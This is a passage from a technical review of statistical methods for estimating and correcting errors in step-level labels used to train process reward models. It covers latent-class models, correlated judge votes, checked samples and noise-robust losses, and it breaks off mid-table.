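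This helps most when each step has only one or two votes, since the PRM can also use what it learned from similar steps. But if all the raters mark the same kind of fluent mistake as correct, the PRM learns to do the same, and its predictions then seem to confirm the raters' labels. The method works only if true labels are easier for the PRM to learn than the raters' mistakes, which isn't guaranteed.

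When there are few items, a prior keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) puts a Dirichlet prior on each row of the confusion matrix, which works roughly like adding imaginary votes to the counts. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses 2.0 imaginary votes for the right label and 0.5 for each wrong one. Suppose 10 of 50 steps are wrong, and a rater accepts four of those 10. The raw false acceptance rate is 0.40, and the imaginary votes lower it to 4.5/12.5 = 0.36. If most steps are correct, the false acceptance rate is estimated from only the few wrong ones, so the prior affects it more than it affects the false rejection rate.

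The GitHub study had only two raters, both language models, so agreement alone couldn't have identified their error rates. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values. With so few raters, the results depend heavily on those labels and on the prior.

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes an R package for the Dawid–Skene model. The documentation for the statistical language Stan explains how to program the model by summing over the hidden label, as in the likelihood above.

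### Weaver: combining verifiers of whole answers

The best-known recent application to model-written reasoning is Weaver, from Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. It labels whole answers, not steps. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 open-weight reward models and judges with up to 72 billion parameters scored them. Weaver used those scores to choose one answer:

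1. It rescales each verifier's scores and converts them to yes-or-no votes, using a small labelled sample to set the threshold.
2. It discards verifiers that accept or reject too many answers, given the estimated share of right ones.
3. It takes the base rate from the labelled sample, then searches for the error rates that best reproduce how often each verifier accepts an answer and how often each pair agrees.
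4. It calculates the probability that each answer is right, and chooses the answer with the highest one.

The third stage uses the same relationship as the covariance formula. Weaver gets the base rate from labels, so it doesn't need a third moment.

The table shows the share of questions for which each method chose a right answer. The average also covers two sets of multiple-choice questions. The last row is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 100.

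| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten top reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

These gains are large, but much of the improvement came from choosing verifiers and setting their thresholds, not from the latent-class model. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues kept all 33 verifiers, the average fell to 79.4% and the GPQA score to 52.0%. When they set every threshold at 0.5 instead of using labels, the average was 79.0%. The labelled sample was still too small to replace the agreement data. Weights learned directly from labels on 1% of the data did 20.1% worse on average than weights learned from all the labels.

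Weaver was also tested on choosing answers, which is easier than estimating error rates. It only has to rank a right answer above the wrong ones, and its estimated false acceptance rates could all be too low without changing the ranking much.

Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, found that Weaver's filtering stage doesn't always transfer. They applied Weaver to programs that check room plans and posters, with about ten human labels per task. The method failed when they filtered only by discarding verifiers with extreme acceptance rates. Once they also tested each verifier on the labelled examples, Weaver generally did better than a majority vote, logistic regression or the single best verifier.

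### AGORA: small sets of items

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) studies the case where there are only a few dozen or a few hundred items. It gives each item a hidden quality θ on a continuous scale. Judge j has a sensitivity αⱼ and thresholds βⱼₖ, and gives a rating of k or higher with probability σ(αⱼθ − βⱼₖ). A prior pulls the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero.

Ahn compared AGORA with Dawid–Skene and a plain average, using five model judges on three collections of text with human ratings. The figures are rank correlations with the human ratings, and the 50-item results are averages over 50 random subsets.

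| Collection | Items | Average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| News summaries | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Dialogue | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translation | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| Translation | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene loses most of its advantage over the average. Ahn attributes this to the method having too many parameters to estimate. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, and with 50 items, 86% of the cells contain fewer than five observations. AGORA estimates only five parameters per judge.

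This explanation doesn't carry over to yes-or-no step labels. A two-by-two confusion matrix has only two free numbers, because each row must add up to one, and AGORA would also need two, a sensitivity and one threshold. AGORA's prior might still help when some judges are nearly useless. When Ahn added up to eight judges that rated at random, Dawid–Skene's correlation on 50 news summaries fell from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. The main lesson for step labels is that 50 items are too few to estimate a large table of error rates, which matters when the label is a position in a solution.

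The probabilities from a Dawid–Skene model can also be used to identify labels that are likely to be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) used them as a baseline for predicting when a panel's majority vote is wrong. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the majority of 17 judges was wrong on 23.0% of items. Among the half of the items with the highest Dawid–Skene confidence, the error rate was 9.3%. The paper's own method, which also uses the judges' stated probabilities and their sensitivity to changes in the prompt, lowered it to 6.2%.

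### Using the first-error position instead

So far each step has counted as a separate item, but a rater's mistakes often cluster within a solution. For example, a rater that finds an error late can mislabel several steps. Treating these mistakes as independent overstates the amount of evidence. Also, if raters stop at the first error they find, one may never label a step that another rejects.

It is better to treat the whole solution as the item and its first-error position as the hidden quantity. A solution with T steps then has T + 1 possible true values: each step, and "none". Each rater reports one of the same values. Writing e for the true position and fᵢ for rater i's report, the likelihood of the reports on one solution is

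Σₑ P(e) ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(fᵢ | e)

This is Dawid–Skene with more than two classes, and the EM algorithm works as before. The prior P(e) can be simple. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if the chance of an error is the same at every step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution.

A full confusion matrix would be too large. For ten-step solutions, it has 11 rows with ten free numbers each, or 110 per rater, which recreates the problem that Ahn describes. But positions have an order, and a rater that misses the right step will often choose a nearby one. So we can describe a rater by how far its reported step is from the right one, and use the same few numbers for solutions of any length.

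If a three-step solution has a 20% chance of a first error at each step reached, the prior probabilities of a first error at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and the probability of no error ("none") is 0.512. Suppose a rater reports an error one step early with probability 0.1, reports it one step late with probability 0.2, misses it with probability 0.1, and otherwise identifies the right step. An error at step 1 can't be reported early, so that 0.1 is added to the probability of reporting step 1. A late report of an error at step 3 would fall after the last step, so it counts as "none". In a flawless solution, the rater reports a false error at each step with probability 0.05.

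| True position | Reports 1 | Reports 2 | Reports 3 | Reports none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

These 16 entries depend on only four numbers.

Suppose three such raters report step 2, step 3 and "none". For an error at step 2, the prior times the probabilities of the three reports is 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00192. The same calculation gives 0.00230 for step 3, 0.00109 for "none" and zero for step 1. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 36%, 43% and 20%. A vote on the position would be a three-way tie, but under the model, the solution is probably flawed and its first step is sound. The prefix labels used by Jia and colleagues can express this directly, as a 100% chance that the solution is still correct after step 1, 64% after step 2 and 20% after step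 3.

Knowing the correct final answer makes the model more informative. If a solution's final answer is wrong, "none" is impossible, and the probabilities become 45% for step 2 and 55% for step 3. We can also measure how often a rater misses an error altogether on these solutions by counting its reports of "none". This rate may be higher for solutions that reach the right answer, where errors are probably harder to see.

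Three raters are still enough in general to identify full confusion matrices, as long as each rater's reports distinguish the possible positions. But Jaffe and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, statistics on single raters and pairs of raters can't in general determine every entry in these matrices, at least when the method reduces the problem to a series of yes-or-no questions.

A form of the swap problem also arises if every rater places every error one step late. The raters then agree perfectly, and the model will estimate that they are all exact. The votes can show that one rater tends to be later than another, but they give little information about whether the whole group is late. This is a realistic risk with rollout labels, because labels from capable completers tend to place errors late on problems the completers usually solve. Adding a rater that doesn't rely on continuations,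 such as a person or a model judge, would reveal the displacement, but only a checked sample would show which labels are right.

### Has anyone done this for step labels?

A model of this kind has a hidden first-error position and separate error rates for several raters. No published work appears to have fitted one to reasoning steps, though several papers contain parts of such a model.

The unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues treats the first-error position as a random variable. It computes the log-probability of a first error at step j by adding the log-probabilities that the earlier steps are correct and that step j is wrong. But the training signal comes from one language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the method doesn't estimate that model's error rates. It scores several solutions together, which improved the accuracy of locating first errors by up to 15 percentage points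 over scoring them separately. High consistency can be a sign of a degenerate answer, because the joint score could become very high when every solution received the same error position, wherever the errors were. The team had to correct for this.

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives each step a hidden true-or-false value and searches for the most probable combination given the correct final answer. It too relies on the probabilities of a single language model. *DC-W2S* (2026), which covers reasoning in biology, uses several raters. It collects labels from rollouts and from judges with different kinds of context, then takes a majority vote on each step. A Dawid–Skene model could use the same votes to estimate how reliable each source is.

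The most similar statistical models come from language processing, where crowd workers mark spans of text such as names. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, model dependence between neighbouring labels, both in the true labels and in each annotator's mistakes, and use priors for annotators who have labelled little. Their method did better than earlier ones on three kinds of text. *Modeling sequential annotations for sequence labeling with crowds* (2022) lists several similar models, including one based on a hidden Markov model, in which each label depends on the previous one. The first-error model is a simple case of this, because a solution that has become wrong stays wrong. The existing methods should therefore be fairly easy to adapt.

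Testing the displacement assumption requires solutions in which several raters have each marked the first error. Most datasets release only the final label, but some newer protocols measure how closely raters agree on the position. Fang and colleagues have a second expert independently label 180 model-written proofs, and they report how often two experts who both reject a proof choose the same step and how often their choices are within one step of each other. If most disagreements are within one step, a few displacement probabilities should describe the experts' labels well. If the choices are scattered across the proof, the experts are probably objecting to different things, and the model would need to include another kind of error.

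## What if raters make the same mistakes, and how much checking repairs it?

Latent-class estimates depend on conditional independence, and ProcessBench's agreement figures provide a way to test that assumption on human experts. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution once three experts, out of at most five, agreed on its first-error position. Suppose that each expert gets a flawed solution wrong with the same probability q, independently of the others, and that wrong answers never coincide. The first three experts then agree with probability (1 − q)³. A fourth expert completes the trio with probability 3q(1 − q)³, because one of the first three must have been wrong. A fifth does so with probability 6q²(1 − q)³, because two of the first four must have been wrong. Among the solutions that the team kept, the shares needing three, four and five experts should therefore be in the proportions

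1 : 3q : 6q²

Zheng and colleagues didn't run this test. A q of about 0.24 fits the first Omni-MATH share, 47.8%, but predicts too many solutions that need a fourth expert and too few that need a fifth. With 759 flawed solutions, chance can't explain gaps of more than nine points, and the table shows the same pattern in the other three portions.

A second version of the test doesn't require fitting q, because the square of the middle share divided by the product of the other two equals 1.5 for any value of q.

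| Flawed solutions | Fourth expert: predicted | Fourth expert: actual | Fifth expert: predicted | Fifth expert: actual | Ratio (1.5 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.4% | 21.3% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| MATH | 30.3% | 24.4% | 10.3% | 16.2% | 0.62 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.2% | 24.1% | 14.0% | 23.1% | 0.48 |
| Omni-MATH | 35.1% | 25.6% | 17.1% | 26.6% | 0.52 |

Varying difficulty produces this pattern. Clear solutions need only three experts and hard ones often need all five, so fewer end at four. Suppose 18% of the flawed solutions are so clear that every expert gets them right, and each expert has only a 48% chance of being right on each of the others. The shares ending at three, four and five experts are then 48%, 25% and 26%, very close to the actual Omni-MATH shares. Any variation in q between solutions pushes the ratio below 1.5. It also breaks conditional independence,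 because one expert's mistake suggests that the solution is hard and that the next expert may get it wrong too.

In that example all the recorded labels are right, since wrong answers never coincide. But the shares fit just as well with an account in which many labels are wrong. Suppose that 30% of the kept solutions are clear, and that in the other 70% each expert chooses between two positions as if by tossing a coin. The shares are then 47.5%, 26.3% and 26.3%. If only one of the two positions is right, 35% of the recorded labels are wrong. That is an extreme case, and many such splits are probably between neighbouring steps that contain the same mistake, but the agreement figures alone can't rule it out.

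### Steps that fool every rater

Shared mistakes do the most damage when they lead raters to the same wrong label. Suppose three raters have the error rates used in earlier examples, a false acceptance rate of 0.4 and a false rejection rate of 0.05, and the base rate is 0.8. This time, 30% of the wrong steps fool all three raters, and each remaining wrong step fools each rater independently with probability 1/7, so every rater's false acceptance rate is still 0.4.

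With unlimited votes, a Dawid–Skene model would estimate that rate as 0.14 and the base rate as 0.86. A step that fools every rater gets the same pattern of votes as a correct step, so the model counts it as correct. Adding more raters with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

The model also greatly underestimates how often a step that all three raters accept is wrong. It puts the chance at about 1 in 1,800, but the true rate is 8%. Checking 200 of these steps is an easy way to test the model. The check should find hardly any mistakes if the model is right, but would find about 16 in this example.

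Ba and colleagues call it "correlation collapse" when a panel looks confident only because its members share a bias. On a benchmark for detecting false statements in model-written text, the majority vote of six judges was wrong on 19.4% of items. Among the half of items with the highest Dawid–Skene confidence, it was still wrong on 12.2%.

### How many votes is one judge worth?

Asking one judge the same question repeatedly is a common way to get more votes. Rahman and colleagues collected sixteen votes per solution from a single judge. But a judge that misunderstands a step is likely to misunderstand it again.

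Zhang and Martinez measured how much repeated votes add. They used seven open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, to judge whole answers instead of steps, and took human labels as the truth. The items came from a benchmark called VerifyBench, with 150 from a balanced split and 100 from a harder split in which most answers were wrong. Each model voted ten times on each item under each of three prompts, two with a reference answer for comparison and one without. This produced 52,500 judgments across 42 settings, one for each combination of model, prompt and split.

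The key quantity is the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two votes on the same item among items with the same true label. It determines how many independent votes N repeated votes are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The N votes count as N independent votes when ρ is 0 and as a single vote when ρ is 1. On the balanced split, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten votes counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent votes. Across all 42 settings, treating the ten votes as independent would typically make the reported standard error 2.7 times too small.

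More votes can't solve this, because the effective number of votes never exceeds 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.7, sixteen votes are worth 1.39 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.43. Model size made no clear difference, and a 26-billion-parameter model had the second-highest correlation under the standard prompt. Accounting for the judges' own difficulty ratings didn't help much either. It removed at most 35% of the excess variation, partly because the judges rated almost every item as easy.

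These figures may be too pessimistic for step labels. The judges were fairly small, and Zhang and Martinez switched off extended reasoning where they could. A judge that reasons at length before each verdict has more chances to reach a different verdict from one vote to the next. Voting also greatly improved QwQ-32B-Preview's ProcessBench score, which would be hard to explain if its votes were nearly always the same. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of ρ for step labels, but anyone with repeated votes on a few hundred checked steps could estimate it.

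### A model that allows for repeated mistakes

Zhang and Martinez first fitted a latent-class model that treats a judge's votes as independent. In all 42 settings, the model's nominal 95% interval for the false acceptance rate excluded the value computed from human labels, and the model underestimated the sum of the two error rates, typically by 0.31.

Correlated votes are often unanimous. If a judge accepts wrong answers 15% of the time and its votes are independent, all ten votes will accept a wrong answer only about six times in a billion. A model that assumes independence therefore treats a unanimously accepted answer as almost certainly right, and it fits the many unanimous items by estimating that both error rates are very small.

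The remedy is to give every item its own chance of acceptance. In the beta-binomial model, these chances follow a beta distribution, whose average is the false acceptance rate a for wrong items and 1 − r for correct ones, where r is the false rejection rate. With base rate π, the number of acceptances k among N votes follows

k ~ (1 − π) · BetaBin(N, as, (1 − a)s) + π · BetaBin(N, (1 − r)s, rs), where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

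If ρ is 0.5 in the example above, a wrong answer gets ten acceptances 2.3% of the time. The model can then fit unanimous mistakes with less distortion of the error rates.

On the balanced split, the new intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 settings and the actual false rejection rate in all 21, but they were about twelve times as wide as the old ones. The average interval for the false acceptance rate spanned 0.53, more than half the possible range, so we can often learn little from ten votes by one judge about what share of mistakes it accepts.

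The model needs at least five votes per item. It has four unknowns (π, a, r and ρ), and three votes provide only three independent frequencies. Four votes provide enough frequencies, but the equations can have two solutions. For example, a base rate of 0.50 with error rates of 0.15 and 0.10 and a ρ of 0.50 gives the same distribution of four-vote counts as a base rate of 0.25 with error rates of 0.38 and 0.05 and a ρ of 0.71. Zhang and Martinez prove that five votes give a unique solution for almost all parameter values.

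Five votes can still be far too few in practice. In simulations where the two error rates added up to 0.25, the beta-binomial model with ten votes underestimated the sum by only 0.016 when ρ was 0.5, but by 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by 0.19 when ρ was 0.9, where it did hardly better than the independent model. Most of the correlations measured under the standard prompt were above 0.7, so for judges like these the beta-binomial model's main benefit is an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

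The results also depend heavily on the judge's acceptance gap, J. The third column of the table gives the chance that the fitted model ranks a right answer above a wrong one; random guessing would score 50%.

| J | Settings | Right answer ranked above wrong one | Average error in base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 48% | 0.335 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 70% | 0.120 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 85% | 0.046 |
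| Above 0.8 | 10 | 96% | 0.027 |

J was zero or negative in seven of the 14 weakest settings, all seven on the harder split with no reference answer. The model assumes a positive J, so in those settings it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. The rollout labels that Xie and colleagues checked had gaps of roughly 0.22 to 0.33, which would put them in the second row.

### What agreement can establish without independence

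The beta-binomial model's estimates depend on assuming a particular shape for the variation between items. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) consider the case where we assume nothing about how raters' mistakes depend on each other. Any pattern of votes is then compatible with any base rate from 0 to 1, because the raters might be voting on a feature unrelated to the truth. Requiring that correct items get at least as many acceptances as wrong ones doesn't help, since equal numbers satisfy the requirement.

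Outside evidence about the error rates narrows the range. Suppose a rater accepts a share A of all steps, and a checked sample shows that its false acceptance rate is at most a and its false rejection rate at most r. The base rate π must then satisfy

(A − a) / (1 − a) ≤ π ≤ A / (1 − r)

If a rater accepts 84% of steps and the limits are 0.4 and 0.05, the base rate lies between 0.73 and 0.88. Having the rater label more steps cannot narrow this range to a single value, which is why the base rate is called "partially identified."

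Chen and colleagues apply the method to 1,000 texts that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 classified as toxic or not. Expert-adjudicated labels put the toxic share at 65%. The method places it between 47% and 74%, using the three models' votes and limits from the expert labels. GPT-4, the most accurate model, set both ends of that range, so the other two didn't narrow it. Recording only how many models voted each way on a text, and not which ones, widens the range to 31%–79%.

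The next table shows the estimates that the independence assumption would have given here. These estimates come from applying the previous section's three-rater formulas to their published vote counts, a calculation the paper doesn't include.

| Model | Toxic texts missed: true | Toxic texts missed: estimated | Harmless texts flagged: true | Harmless texts flagged: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
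| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 3.4% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.8% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude-2 | 65.5% | 57.1% | 13.7% | 10.6% |

The formulas put the toxic share at 51% instead of 65%, and GPT-4's miss rate at about a sixth of its true value. A user couldn't detect these errors from the output, because every estimate is plausible. The errors arose because the models often made the same mistakes. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic texts and wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless ones, whereas independent mistakes would give 4.5% and 0.3%, respectively.

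These are older models from only two developers, and toxicity is more subjective than algebra. Still, using different models doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing raters and finding doubtful labels than for measuring how often raters are wrong.

### Correcting a rate with a checked sample

A checked sample gives direct estimates of a rater's two error rates, and with those we can correct the share of steps it accepts. That share is, as before,

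A = a + πJ

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (A − a) / J

If a rater accepts 84% of steps and has a false acceptance rate of 0.4 and a J of 0.55, the implied base rate of correct steps is (0.84 − 0.4)/0.55 = 0.8.

Because the formula divides by J, it magnifies errors when J is small. Suppose a rollout procedure has a false acceptance rate of 0.58 and a false rejection rate of 0.20, and half of the steps are correct. It accepts 69% of all steps. If the checked sample gives a false acceptance rate of 0.53, five points too low, the corrected base rate is 0.59 rather than 0.50.

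An error of that size is easy to make, because the false acceptance rate can be estimated only from wrong steps. If the base rate is 0.8 and 200 steps are checked at random, about 40 of them will be wrong. A false acceptance rate of 0.4 estimated from 40 steps has a standard error of 0.08. The false rejection rate, estimated from the other 160, has a standard error of less than 0.02.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the two rates. It starts with the rater's average label over all the unchecked steps and adds the average difference between the true label and the rater's label in a random checked sample:

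π̂ = average rater label (unchecked) + average of (true label − rater label) (checked)

If the rater accepts 83% of the checked steps but only 79% are correct, it overestimates the share of correct steps by 4 percentage points. If it accepts 84% of the unchecked steps, the corrected estimate is 84 − 4 = 80%. This correction doesn't depend on how mistakes arise, so correlated votes and deceptive steps don't bias it. The checked steps only need to be a random sample with correct labels.

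With a good rater, this method is more precise than using the checked labels alone. At the error rates from the 0.8 example, adding the rater's labels improves precision about as much as checking a third more items would. With a poor rater, the method is less precise than the checked labels alone. In a simulation by Zhang and Martinez with 500 items, 50 of them checked, the method's typical error was 0.048 at a J of 0.75, compared with 0.068 for the checked labels alone. At a J of 0.20, its typical error was 0.089, compared with 0.065 for the checked labels alone.

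Their beta-binomial model can also use checked labels, and in the same simulation it did about as well as either method, or better. This is to be expected, because the simulated data followed the model's assumptions.

### What checking doesn't repair

Zhang and Martinez also tested their model on the real judgments after revealing the truth for 10% of items. In the 35 settings with a positive J, the average error in the base rate fell from 0.122 to 0.027. In the other seven, it fell from 0.273 to 0.040. These gains are somewhat overstated because they chose the revealed items so that the proportion of right answers among them matched the whole set. A random sample wouldn't match so well. For example, five random items from the harder split would include no right answer about a quarter of the time.

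The ranking of single items got worse in the 35 settings with a positive J, where the chance of ranking an unchecked right answer above an unchecked wrong one fell from 81% to 75%. When a judge accepts right and wrong answers almost equally often, its votes on an item give little information about whether that item is right, and checking other items adds none. The ranking got worse because the version of the model that uses checked labels doesn't assume a positive J, so with only a few labels and a weak judge, it sometimes treated acceptance as a sign of a wrong answer.

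By checking a few hundred steps, a developer can estimate that 12% of a PRM dataset's labels are wrong, but not which ones. To fix individual labels, the developer needs a better rater or has to check the steps one by one.

### Where checked steps can come from

Human experts are the usual source of checked labels, but they work slowly and make mistakes too. If they miss the same subtle mistakes as the judge, the checked sample will make the judge look more accurate than it is. Two other sources avoid this problem by determining the correct labels mechanically.

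The first is to plant errors. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a generator that builds correct and erroneous versions of symbolic reasoning chains. The generator records the status of every step and the type of any error, and keeps both out of the PRM's input. Planting errors provides many more wrong steps than the 40 in a random sample. If a judge accepts 90 of 300 planted errors, its false acceptance rate on them is 0.30, with a standard error below 0.03.

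Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that altering solutions produces "artificial and unnatural errors". An arithmetic slip in an otherwise sensible line is probably easier to notice than a misreading of the problem that shapes the whole solution. The miss rate on planted errors is therefore probably a minimum for the rate on natural ones.

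The second source is formal verification, which can label mistakes that a model made on its own. Kamoi and colleagues had two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, write solutions in a formal language, and used the programs Z3 and Isabelle to check each step. In logic problems, a step is wrong if its premises could all be true while its conclusion is false. A solution may conclude "B" from "A implies B" and "A", because no assignment of truth values makes the premises true and "B" false. If the next step concludes "C" from "B" and "A implies B", Z3 finds an assignment that makes both premises true and "C" false, so the step is wrong.

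The resulting dataset, FoVer-40K, has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Half of the steps come from logic problems and half from proofs that check answers to grade-school word problems. PRMs trained on it also improved on ordinary written mathematics. On ProcessBench, the chance of scoring a correct step above a wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for a PRM built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 76% to 86% for one built on Qwen 2.5 7B. When the same PRMs chose among seven solutions to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose by less than two points.

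Data like this has two limitations as a checked sample. First, the program judges each step on its own, so it counts a valid inference from an earlier mistake as correct, which doesn't match labels that treat everything after the first error as wrong. Second, a judge's error rates on short formal proofs may differ greatly from its rates on Olympiad solutions in prose. Translating prose into a formal language also introduces errors, as the disputed Lean labels in the LeanPRM data showed.

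Planning problems offer similar certainty outside mathematics. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses problems written in PDDL, a language that specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes, so simple rules are enough to determine whether each step of a plan is allowed.

For ordinary mathematics, a calculator or algebra program can check parts of a step. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses external tools to verify every intermediate step and combines the results with feedback from a tree search over possible continuations. Its model was trained on only 40,000 automatically labelled samples, a tenth of the data used for the best comparable PRM, yet scored up to 26% higher in relative terms on ProcessBench. A checked sample should use only the tool's result, because the search feedback depends partly on the chance of reaching the right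 answer. Tools can still miss errors in reasoning. For example, a calculator will confirm that 12 × 7 = 84 even if the solution should have added the two numbers.

### Do error rates carry over to another model's solutions?

Measuring a rater once and reusing the result for every model whose solutions it labels requires the rater's error rates to be the same for all those models. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this assumption "strong constancy" in *LLMs Judging LLMs*. With yes-or-no labels and a positive J, it is enough to rank the models even if nobody knows the error rates. The acceptance rate is a + πJ, so a model with a larger share of correct steps has a higher acceptance rate.

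A weaker version allows a judge to treat its own answers differently. Ranking is then still possible in principle but requires at least two judges and four models. With three or more grades, such as PRM800K's positive, neutral and negative, neither version guarantees the right order. When the team varied its assumptions about judge quality, rankings on GPQA were robust but those on Omni-MATH were not.

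A constant error rate is a strong assumption for step labels. A stronger model tends to make subtler mistakes, and its solutions may be longer or terser. Rollout labels depend on the completer's chance of solving each problem, so their error rates change whenever the mix of problems changes.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out exactly how much harm this does. Suppose the checked sample gives error rates a₀ and r₀, with an acceptance gap J₀, but the rates on the new model's solutions are a₁ and r₁. The corrected base rate is then off by

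[π(r₀ − r₁) + (1 − π)(a₁ − a₀)] / J₀

Suppose a judge accepted 25% of an older model's wrong steps and rejected 5% of its correct ones. The judge accepts 40% of a newer model's wrong steps because they are subtler. If 80% of the newer model's steps are correct, correcting with the older model's error rates gives an estimate of 84%. An older model with 83% correct steps would be estimated accurately but wrongly rank below the newer one. Taking a majority of many votes from the judge doesn't reliably help, because it makes the judge more consistent on each solution, including those it usually gets wrong.

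The best evidence that such shifts happen comes from judges of web agents (models that carry out tasks in a browser). Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges, which recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of task records and 18% to 48% on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer records differ in other ways, but a rate measured on short records would be wrong for an agent that produces long ones.

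One response is to measure error rates separately for each kind of solution, but this takes a lot of checking. Ameur and colleagues simulated records of 48 kinds of solution. With 600 checked records, the kinds with enough checks to use made up only 21% of the new agent's work, and even with 4,800 they made up 80%. Checking a random 12% of the new agent's own records worked much better. The average error in its estimated success rate was about 0.02, compared with 0.19 for the first approach with 600 checked records and 0.08 with 4,800.

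The simplest safe rule for step labels is therefore to draw the checked sample from the same solutions that the rater is labelling, and to draw a new sample when the model changes. A checker can look more often at steps whose labels are doubtful, provided that every step has a known chance of selection and each check is weighted by the inverse of that chance. For example, a step chosen with probability 0.1 counts ten times.

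People who check steps in batches are also tempted to stop as soon as the interval looks narrow enough. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 records. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed for repeated inspection, did so in 99.5% of runs, but its intervals were wider.

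## What do noise-robust training methods assume, and do step labels fit?

Noise-robust training methods are designed to produce a good PRM when we don't know which labels are wrong. They change the loss, drop suspicious labels or rewrite them. Researchers developed most of these methods for image and text classifiers, and each assumes something about how labels go wrong.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines the three usual types of label noise. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends only on the true label, so one false acceptance rate and one false rejection rate fully describe a rater's errors. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the step's content, as it does for rollout labels.

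Symmetric noise is fairly harmless. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that it preserves the expected ranking of models. If a share η of labels is flipped at random, a model with true error e disagrees with the labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)e

With η = 0.2, a model that is wrong 10% of the time still scores better against the labels than one that is wrong 20% of the time. The first disagrees with 26% of labels and the second with 32%.

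Unequal error rates can reverse the ranking of two PRMs. The rater from earlier examples has a false acceptance rate (a) of 0.4 and a false rejection rate (r) of 0.05, with a base rate of 0.8. A PRM that correctly classifies 90% of right steps and 90% of wrong steps agrees with 80.4% of this rater's labels. A useless PRM that accepts every step agrees with 84%, so a developer who chooses between them by agreement with noisy validation labels will pick it.

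### Correcting the loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, remove this bias by changing the loss. Let p be the PRM's score for a step, and write ℓ(correct) = −log p and ℓ(wrong) = −log(1 − p) for the ordinary losses. The corrected losses are

label "correct": [(1 − a) ℓ(correct) − r ℓ(wrong)] / J

label "wrong": [(1 − r) ℓ(wrong) − a ℓ(correct)] / J

Suppose p is 0.9. The ordinary loss is 0.11 if the label is "correct" and 2.30 if it is "wrong", and the corrected losses are −0.09 and 3.90. The rater accepts a truly correct step 95% of the time, so the average corrected loss for such a step is 0.95 × (−0.09) + 0.05 × 3.90 = 0.11. The rater accepts a wrong step 40% of the time, so the average is 0.4 × (−0.09) + 0.6 × 3.90 = 2.30. The corrected loss is called unbiased because, averaged over the rater's random mistakes, it equals the ordinary loss on the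 true label.

The correction increases variance. The difference between the two corrected losses is the ordinary difference divided by J, so a small J makes each label's effect very large. The table compares the worked example with two of the completers that Xie and colleagues tested, using the error rates estimated earlier from their results.

| Rater | J | Loss if labelled "correct" | Loss if labelled "wrong" | Standard deviation, truly correct step |
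|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0 |
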